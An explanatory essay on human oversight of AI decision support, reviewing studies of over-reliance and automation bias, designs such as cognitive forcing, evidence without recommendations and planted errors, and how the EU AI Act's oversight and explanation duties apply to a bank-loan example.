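Leaving out the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced over-reliance. People also rejected right advice more often with both designs, though these increases could be chance. If the figures are accurate, highlighting led to better decisions only when the AI was wrong in more than about 44 per cent of these disagreements, and few organisations would use such an AI. Highlighting mostly made people more willing to object, and only slightly improved their ability to tell right advice from wrong (signal detection d′ rose from about 0.3 to 0.4).

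With the reminder, d′ rose to about 0.7, and this was the only change that significantly improved the combined score for using right advice and resisting wrong advice (p = 0.04). The improvement would not remain significant after a standard correction for comparing three designs. It is also hard to explain, because the reminder was identical on every answer and so didn't indicate which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the argument. Participants saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary.

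None of the changes reliably improved the combined score on the jar task. When the advice left out the final step of the calculation, the share of people who completely ignored unhelpful advice rose from 15 to 43 per cent, but the share who ignored helpful advice also rose, from 9 to 33 per cent. Many people probably preferred their own estimate to doing the sum. People given the incomplete calculation spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first answer, as people given ordinary advice, but this isn't evidence that they checked it better.

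Every participant had to answer alone first, which is itself a kind of forcing, so the experiment can't show how the changes affect someone who would otherwise approve the AI's answer without reading it.

Showing uncertainty helps only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Highlighting uncertain words is a poor guide to errors, because a model can assign low probability to the wording of a true statement and high probability to every word of a false one. Confidence figures for a whole answer can also mislead. On Cohen's logic questions, ChatGPT-5's confidence in a wrong option was often close to 100%. In Buçinca's experiment, adding a confidence figure to doubtful suggestions did not significantly improve on an explanation alone.

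Microsoft's (2024) review of about 50 papers is more positive. The measures it lists as reducing over-reliance include having an AI express uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure", and criticize its own answers. But these measures may only make people more willing to object, as highlighting mostly did.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The designs above leave people with an answer to accept or reject. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that the recommendation itself is the problem. He compares two imaginary friends, both with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most AI decision-support systems work like Bluster, but when Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred,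 only three chose Bluster.

Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option and doesn't necessarily recommend one. He bases it on studies of experts, who tend to use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. A recommendation can fix a person's attention on one option before this process starts. In the bank, the officer might select "approve" and see the applicant's profit listed in favour and her irregular deposits against. The officer could then do the same for "refuse".

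Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. It is a better fit for the officer who read the tax returns than for her colleague with sixty files.

One way to produce such evidence is to calculate how strongly each fact favours an option, which statisticians call the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the option is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

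Suppose irregular deposits appear in the files of 30 per cent of people who default and 10 per cent of people who repay. Their weight in favour of default is log 3, or about 1.1. If a healthy profit appears in the files of 20 per cent of people who default and 60 per cent of people who repay, its weight is about −1.1, so the two facts cancel out. Adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent within each group, which is often untrue.

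In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used this method in two experiments where people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The third group made the most accurate decisions. They over-relied less than the group that saw the prediction, but under-relied slightly more. Since they saw no prediction, their over-reliance can only mean that their answers matched the AI's when it was wrong.

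In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked participants to estimate the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each person. Participants could earn up to £6 for accuracy. One group could click buttons to see the evidence on either side, while other groups saw the evidence immediately, received a recommendation, got both, or got neither. The buttons didn't significantly improve decisions, and people engaged only superficially with the evidence.

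The two results may differ because Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. Kornowicz's task also involved many more facts. His result points to a risk of disengagement, because removing the recommendation doesn't make people examine the evidence that replaces it.

Benk and Miller tested whether AI recommendations change how much evidence people require. They asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The table shows how far each design lowered the criterion, c, which here measures how much evidence people needed before reporting a theme. People working alone had a c of about 1.16.

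| AI support | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

All three designs with recommendations made people more willing to report a theme, and the effect was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at spotting themes but were no less affected by the recommendations.

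Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and conclude that designs without recommendations preserve people's own standards. But the estimated change of −0.09 for people who saw no recommendation is compatible with a true change anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.03, so they may have shifted as much as those who saw only a recommendation. People working alone were also very cautious, so a lower criterion isn't necessarily worse.

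Decisions took longer without a recommendation (48.5 seconds each, compared with 28.9). The extra time may be worthwhile for a difficult loan, but it removes much of the reason for automating easier ones. The design also can't remove every bias, because the AI still supplies the evidence. If the AI mistakes irregular deposits for unemployment, it will list "no regular income" as evidence against approval. Le's participants paid more attention to the displayed evidence than to their own background knowledge, which could make such a mistake harder to notice.

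### Checking the AI's answer and still believing it

In many experiments, people who accept a wrong answer may not have checked it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which checking was part of the job. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

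The freelancers gave the probability of each answer three times: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research, during which they recorded their screens. They knew GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Its true accuracy was 75 per cent.

Doing their own research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among the freelancers in a second wave, who earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who finds a website that agrees with one of the AI's claims may become more confident in the AI's conclusion, even though the mistake is in another claim.

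The experiment can't fully separate this bias from the difficulty of the questions, since online sources could have misled people who had never seen the AI's answer. Only ten people worked without AI. They averaged 73 per cent correct, almost the same as the freelancers with AI, but their individual scores ranged from 50 to 90 per cent. Still, the freelancers clearly didn't fail for lack of checking, so a rule requiring overseers to spend 20 minutes on each case would have changed little.

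Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, written by the same AI, to help them test its answer. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those without the list. They also moved less toward the AI's answer when it was right, but no less when it was wrong. Experts judged that only about 40 per cent of the points would send a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidance might have helped.

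An earlier experiment in the same paper had a more promising result. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four questions each on similar subjects. Everyone guessed an answer and then questioned a language model that was right on three of the four. Before questioning the model, half the participants read its arguments for both answers.

These arguments made people more cautious about the model. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up about 83 per cent sure of the model's answer without the arguments and 74 per cent sure with them. People who had read both arguments were right significantly more often when the model was wrong, and the researchers found no corresponding loss in accuracy when it was right.

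The finding about wrong answers came from an unplanned analysis, and accuracy across all questions did not improve significantly. People who read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others and 75 per cent for the model alone. Those who read both also stated less accurate probabilities overall, because they were less sure of a model that was usually right. Even so, showing people both arguments is one of the few designs that seem to reduce over-reliance without measurably increasing how often they reject right answers.

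### Sending people only the doubtful cases

An organisation can also reduce the number of cases that people check. In selective referral, the system decides high-confidence cases itself and sends the rest to an overseer, who has more time for each and is more likely to find errors.

Suppose a bank's system makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and an officer who rushes through all 100 catches four of the errors. If the bank sends her only the 20 recommendations that the system is least sure about, and these contain six of the errors, she may catch five. The bank then misses five errors instead of six, and she has far fewer recommendations to review. But if those 20 contain only three errors, the bank will miss at least seven however carefully she works.

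The method therefore depends on the system having low confidence when it is wrong. A system that mistakes irregular deposits for unemployment may refuse the self-employed applicant with high confidence, so the file might never reach a person. The bank could find such errors, and estimate how many it was missing, by also sending reviewers a random sample of high-confidence cases.

A related design sends every case to a person but withholds the AI's advice on some. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people always saw an explanation but saw a recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. Participants thought more independently and over-relied on the AI less.

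*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that withholding some advice also affects how people treat the rest. People who consider themselves experts should accept more of the remaining advice, because they have fewer tiring decisions to make about whether to trust the AI. People who feel less expert should get no such relief, because they still face the decision and also have to interpret the lack of advice. More acceptance is an improvement only if the remaining advice is more reliable, and it could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

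Buçinca and colleagues also suggest using cognitive forcing selectively, on the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would limit the annoyance and the number of correct suggestions that people reject. But it would require accurately predicting when the person and the AI are both about to be wrong.

### Planting known errors

Overseers may stop looking for errors because they rarely find one. An organisation can change this by mixing known errors with the real outputs and telling overseers afterwards whether they caught them. In airport security, where real weapons are rare and therefore easier to miss, software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test.

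The cost-benefit model of checking shows why this might work. Suppose a loan system is wrong one time in 100, a check has a 50 per cent chance of revealing an error, and missing an error is as bad for the officer as losing 100 minutes. Checking then saves him an average of half a minute, so he won't check if it takes two minutes. If the bank replaces four of the other 99 recommendations with planted errors, five in 100 are wrong and checking saves him an average of 2.5 minutes, which makes a two-minute check worthwhile. This works only if missing a planted error matters to him as much as missing a real one, which is why the method includes feedback and consequences.

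Planted errors also measure how well officers catch mistakes. If an officer catches 40 out of 50, the bank can estimate that she would catch between about 67 and 89 per cent of similar errors. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, because officers who learn to spot misspelt names may still overlook a misread bank statement. The bank must also remove every planted refusal before it reaches an applicant.

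The method may increase under-reliance, because people who expect more errors will object on weaker evidence. It also seems better suited to disengagement than to automation bias. A screener who notices a gun knows what it is, but a loan officer can read the tax returns and still defer to the system. Regularly seeing that the system can be wrong might make the officer more willing to overrule it, but an experiment would have to test that separate effect.

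The experiments on AI advice described so far used wrong answers to measure over-reliance, not to prevent it. The closest comparison is Dell'Acqua's study, in which recruiters who expected more errors from their tool took longer but were hardly more accurate.

### Changing the job

Some causes of disengagement lie outside the interface, such as an impossible workload or a job that feels pointless. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, explored these with 12 people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. In four workshops, the graders had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then designed a better interface on paper.

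Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and realised that they couldn't finish. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One psychologist knew that her job was to oversee the AI, but she fell back into old habits because the exam's layout was familiar.

To check fewer answers, the graders suggested starting with the marks for which the AI's confidence was lowest, unusual answers, or students who had narrowly failed. One grader found the work more satisfying after deciding to look for students whom the AI had failed unfairly, but an overseer with that aim would overlook marks that were too high. Others considered checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which might keep them interested but miss the errors that matter.

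Several proposals concerned the grader's role. Graders wanted to know who was responsible for mistakes, to choose the order of their work and to see the effect of their corrections. Two groups removed the button for accepting each mark and kept only one for finishing the task, so that nobody would feel obliged to mark every answer again. This avoids a meaningless click, but it also makes checked answers look the same as unopened ones.

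Faas and colleagues draw on Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. An explanation can supply only some of the knowledge. If the bank gives an officer sixty files and no authority to overrule the system, a better explanation won't change the outcome.

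The workshops show what overseers want, but not whether it would help them catch errors. They were short, involved few people and didn't measure accuracy. Some wishes could conflict with good oversight. For example, two groups wanted the AI to have a human-like character so that the work would feel less lonely, which Faas and colleagues note may increase bias.

In the table below, "not measured" means that the studies discussed here give no result for that effect.

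| Design | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Continued checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Lower in the main test, mixed since | Not measured directly, possibly slightly higher | Not measured |
| Reminder to verify | Slightly lower on logic questions | No clear change | Not measured |
| Highlighted uncertainty | Lower on logic questions | Possibly higher | Longer reading in one session |
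| Answer left out | Lower | Higher on estimates | Longer reading in one session |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Lower in one study | Slightly higher in that study | Superficial use of evidence in another study |
| Arguments for both answers | Lower in an unplanned analysis | No clear change | Not measured |
| AI-written research guidance | No clear change | Possibly higher | Not measured, because research was compulsory |
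| Selective referral | Not measured | Not measured | None on cases the system decides alone |
| Planted errors | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Changes to the job | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

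## Do laws on human oversight expect too much of explanations?

The European Union's AI Act relies more on the people who supervise AI systems than on explanations. Providers must help overseers interpret outputs and stay aware of automation bias, but the oversight rules don't expressly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. The Act also gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation, which can be useful even if no overseer reads it.

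### What the AI Act requires

The main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers (Annex I of the Act). Others are used in sensitive areas such as education and credit scoring (Annex III). The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, a software company would be the provider and the bank the deployer.

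Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is and when it may create risks. They must also describe its ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore argue that a risk-scoring system with good instructions complies, even if the officer using it never sees a reason for an individual score.

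The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on an output. That wording seems broad enough to cover both loan officers.

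Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, is the only use for which Article 14 requires people to verify each identification before acting on it. Two people must separately confirm a match. If each would wrongly confirm 30 per cent of false matches, and they judged independently, 9 per cent would get past both. If the second person always trusted the first, 30 per cent would. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

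The right to an explanation belongs to the person affected. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, it covers decisions that rely on most Annex III systems, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in that person's view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the bank, the applicant would receive this explanation rather than the loan officer.

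| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: information for deployers | Provider | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14: design for human oversight | Provider | Same dates |
| Article 26: competent overseers | Deployer | Same dates |
| Article 86: explanation for affected people | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date did not move, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date for the right to an explanation. But the right covers only systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, and the classification rules don't apply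 until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

Many high-risk systems may be exempt from the duties for longer, because the Act will apply to those already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps using an unchanged loan system from 2026 may never have to comply, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Employers already have a general duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI, but the amendments specify that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

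### Why awareness is a weak requirement

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one to tell people that the bias exists. Such a notice probably wouldn't help either loan officer much. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their aid could fail, and most still followed its wrong instructions. An officer with sixty files can know about automation bias and still not have time to open them.

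Some of the more promising remedies, such as a smaller workload, can make automation bias less likely without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias. This is a sensible reading of the article as a whole, but a provider could dispute it because the clause on automation bias mentions only awareness.

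The Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. A provider that wants to avoid a fine could therefore design a screen that makes officers too ready to object. The additional mistakes would harm the bank and the applicants whose sound approvals the officers overruled. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep humans in charge of decisions. That choice is easier to defend when a needless objection only delays a decision than when it denies someone a loan.

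The duties also don't match the causes of the problem. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, while the bank controls workload, training and whether officers have to answer for their decisions. The clause on automation bias binds only the company. Article 26 requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles belong together, so deployers such as the bank should also have to address the causes they control. Otherwise, nobody would clearly be responsible for the sixty files.

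A provider can sometimes avoid these duties altogether. A system in an Annex III area doesn't count as high-risk if it meets certain conditions and the provider itself judges, before launch, that it poses no significant risk. One of these conditions covers systems that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a system meant only to support a decision can still sway that decision. Automation bias could therefore undermine the reason for exempting a system from the rule that mentions this bias.

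### The difficulty of proving bias

Suppose the self-employed applicant complains that the officer who read her tax returns gave in to the system. In the earlier comparison-group example, officers refused 10 per cent of such files when they didn't see the recommendation and 40 per cent when they did. If the recommendation never prevented a refusal, it caused three in four of the refusals by officers who saw it. Nobody could tell whether hers was one of them, and few banks would have run the experiment needed to produce these figures.

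Laux and Ruschemeier reach the same conclusion about single decisions. Researchers usually need many observations to establish a bias, and re-enacting an oversight process would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records, including time stamps that might reveal lapses of attention.

Such records would expose disengagement more easily than automation bias, even though the Act names the latter. An officer who confirmed sixty refusals in ten minutes spent an average of ten seconds on each and can't have read the files. His colleague's records would show that she opened the tax returns and spent time on them, so she would look like an exemplary overseer even if she had deferred to the system.

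An expert also needs to know what the right decision was, which people may dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If a firm interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The overseer might still reasonably consider it fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't rely on a fixed threshold like this one. An overseer who accepts the system's shortlist may have over-relied on it by one standard but not by another.

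Data protection law provides another route, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an automated score was decisive in the final decision on a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if a person had the power to change it and the bank had met its oversight duties under the AI Act. A bank whose officers confirm every automated result may therefore face a legal problem even if no one proves what a particular officer was thinking.

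### Rules that people cannot carry out

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies assign them. As a result, the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews its outputs, although that person catches few errors. The agency and the vendor can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

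Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit this case to public review and obtain democratic approval before adopting the system. A bank could gather similar evidence by planting known errors among its files during a trial. If its officers caught all of 14 representative errors, the bank could be 95 per cent confident that their catch rate was above 80 per cent. The officers might no longer be checking a year later, so the bank would have to repeat the trial.

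Weak oversight may still be better than none. An officer who catches three errors in ten protects three applicants, and a rule requiring strong evidence could delay systems that make fewer mistakes than people do. But Green worries that the promise of oversight changes which systems get approved. If the bank adopts a poor system only because there is a human reviewer, the seven uncaught errors are partly a result of the oversight policy. The argument for weak oversight is stronger for systems that would be acceptable even without a reviewer.

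Some regulators share Green's doubts about what human overseers can do. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists twelve mistaken assumptions. One is that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight. Others are that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that overseers have the authority to decide, and that people and machines work better together.

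The same document recommends making a system's decisions explainable. The two positions are compatible if explanations help only under the right conditions. The document also warns against making the overseer a scapegoat when the system fails, and calls for enough time to review decisions, fair working conditions, audits, and checks on samples of cases. The loan officer with sixty files would need several of these measures before a better explanation helped him much.

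*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots and corrects wrong outputs. In synergy, the person also leaves correct outputs alone, and does both well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. Synergy matches calibrated reliance, and few of the experiments on explanations have achieved it. A law could reasonably require a reliable handover where expecting synergy would be unrealistic.

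### Explanations for applicants and auditors

Even if explanations rarely help an overseer catch errors, other people can use them, whether or not the overseer has noticed a problem. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people need reasons in order to detect mistakes, recognise discrimination and decide whether to complain.

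The cost-benefit model of checking suggests why this could work. If the bank tells the self-employed applicant that it refused her for having "no regular income", she can see at once that this is false. Checking takes her little effort and is likely to reveal the error, because she knows her own finances and has only one file to think about. She has a strong reason to check because she bears the loss herself. The officer may have none of these advantages. The applicant can also send the bank evidence that its system never had.

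BEUC relies partly on the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An algorithm had rated a woman who wanted a phone contract as financially unreliable, and the company refused to explain why, citing trade secrets among other defences. The court held that the GDPR entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. BEUC argues that the same reasoning should apply to Article 86. It also wants companies to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse. These are a campaigning organisation's legal arguments, and they don't show how often explanations lead to successful complaints.

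Auditors can use explanations to find patterns that they could not see in a single case. Suppose the bank's 50 officers process 3,000 applications a day, and the system misreads irregular deposits in one of every 200 files. Each officer would meet the mistake about once every three days and might think it was an isolated error. An analyst who grouped a month's refusals by stated reason could find about 300 of these cases under "no regular income", and checking a sample against tax returns would expose the fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this systemic oversight and distinguishes it from real-time oversight of individual outputs. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual duties.

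These uses also have limits. Applicants rarely complain about loans that the bank should have refused, so contestation mostly catches wrongful refusals. It also happens after the decision, which may be too late for someone who needed urgent medical treatment. And a complaint may go back to an officer who defers to the system again, although she would now have the applicant's evidence and a specific claim to answer.

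People who contest or audit a decision can also need a faithful explanation where an overseer could manage without one, as with the maze paths. If the bank's system refused the applicant because of her postcode but the letter says "no regular income", she might win her case without learning the real reason. An auditor who sorted thousands of refusals by their stated reasons wouldn't find it either. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* addresses this by requiring an account of how the result actually came about. Article 86 requires only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a bank might try to comply by giving the officer's reasons rather than the system's.
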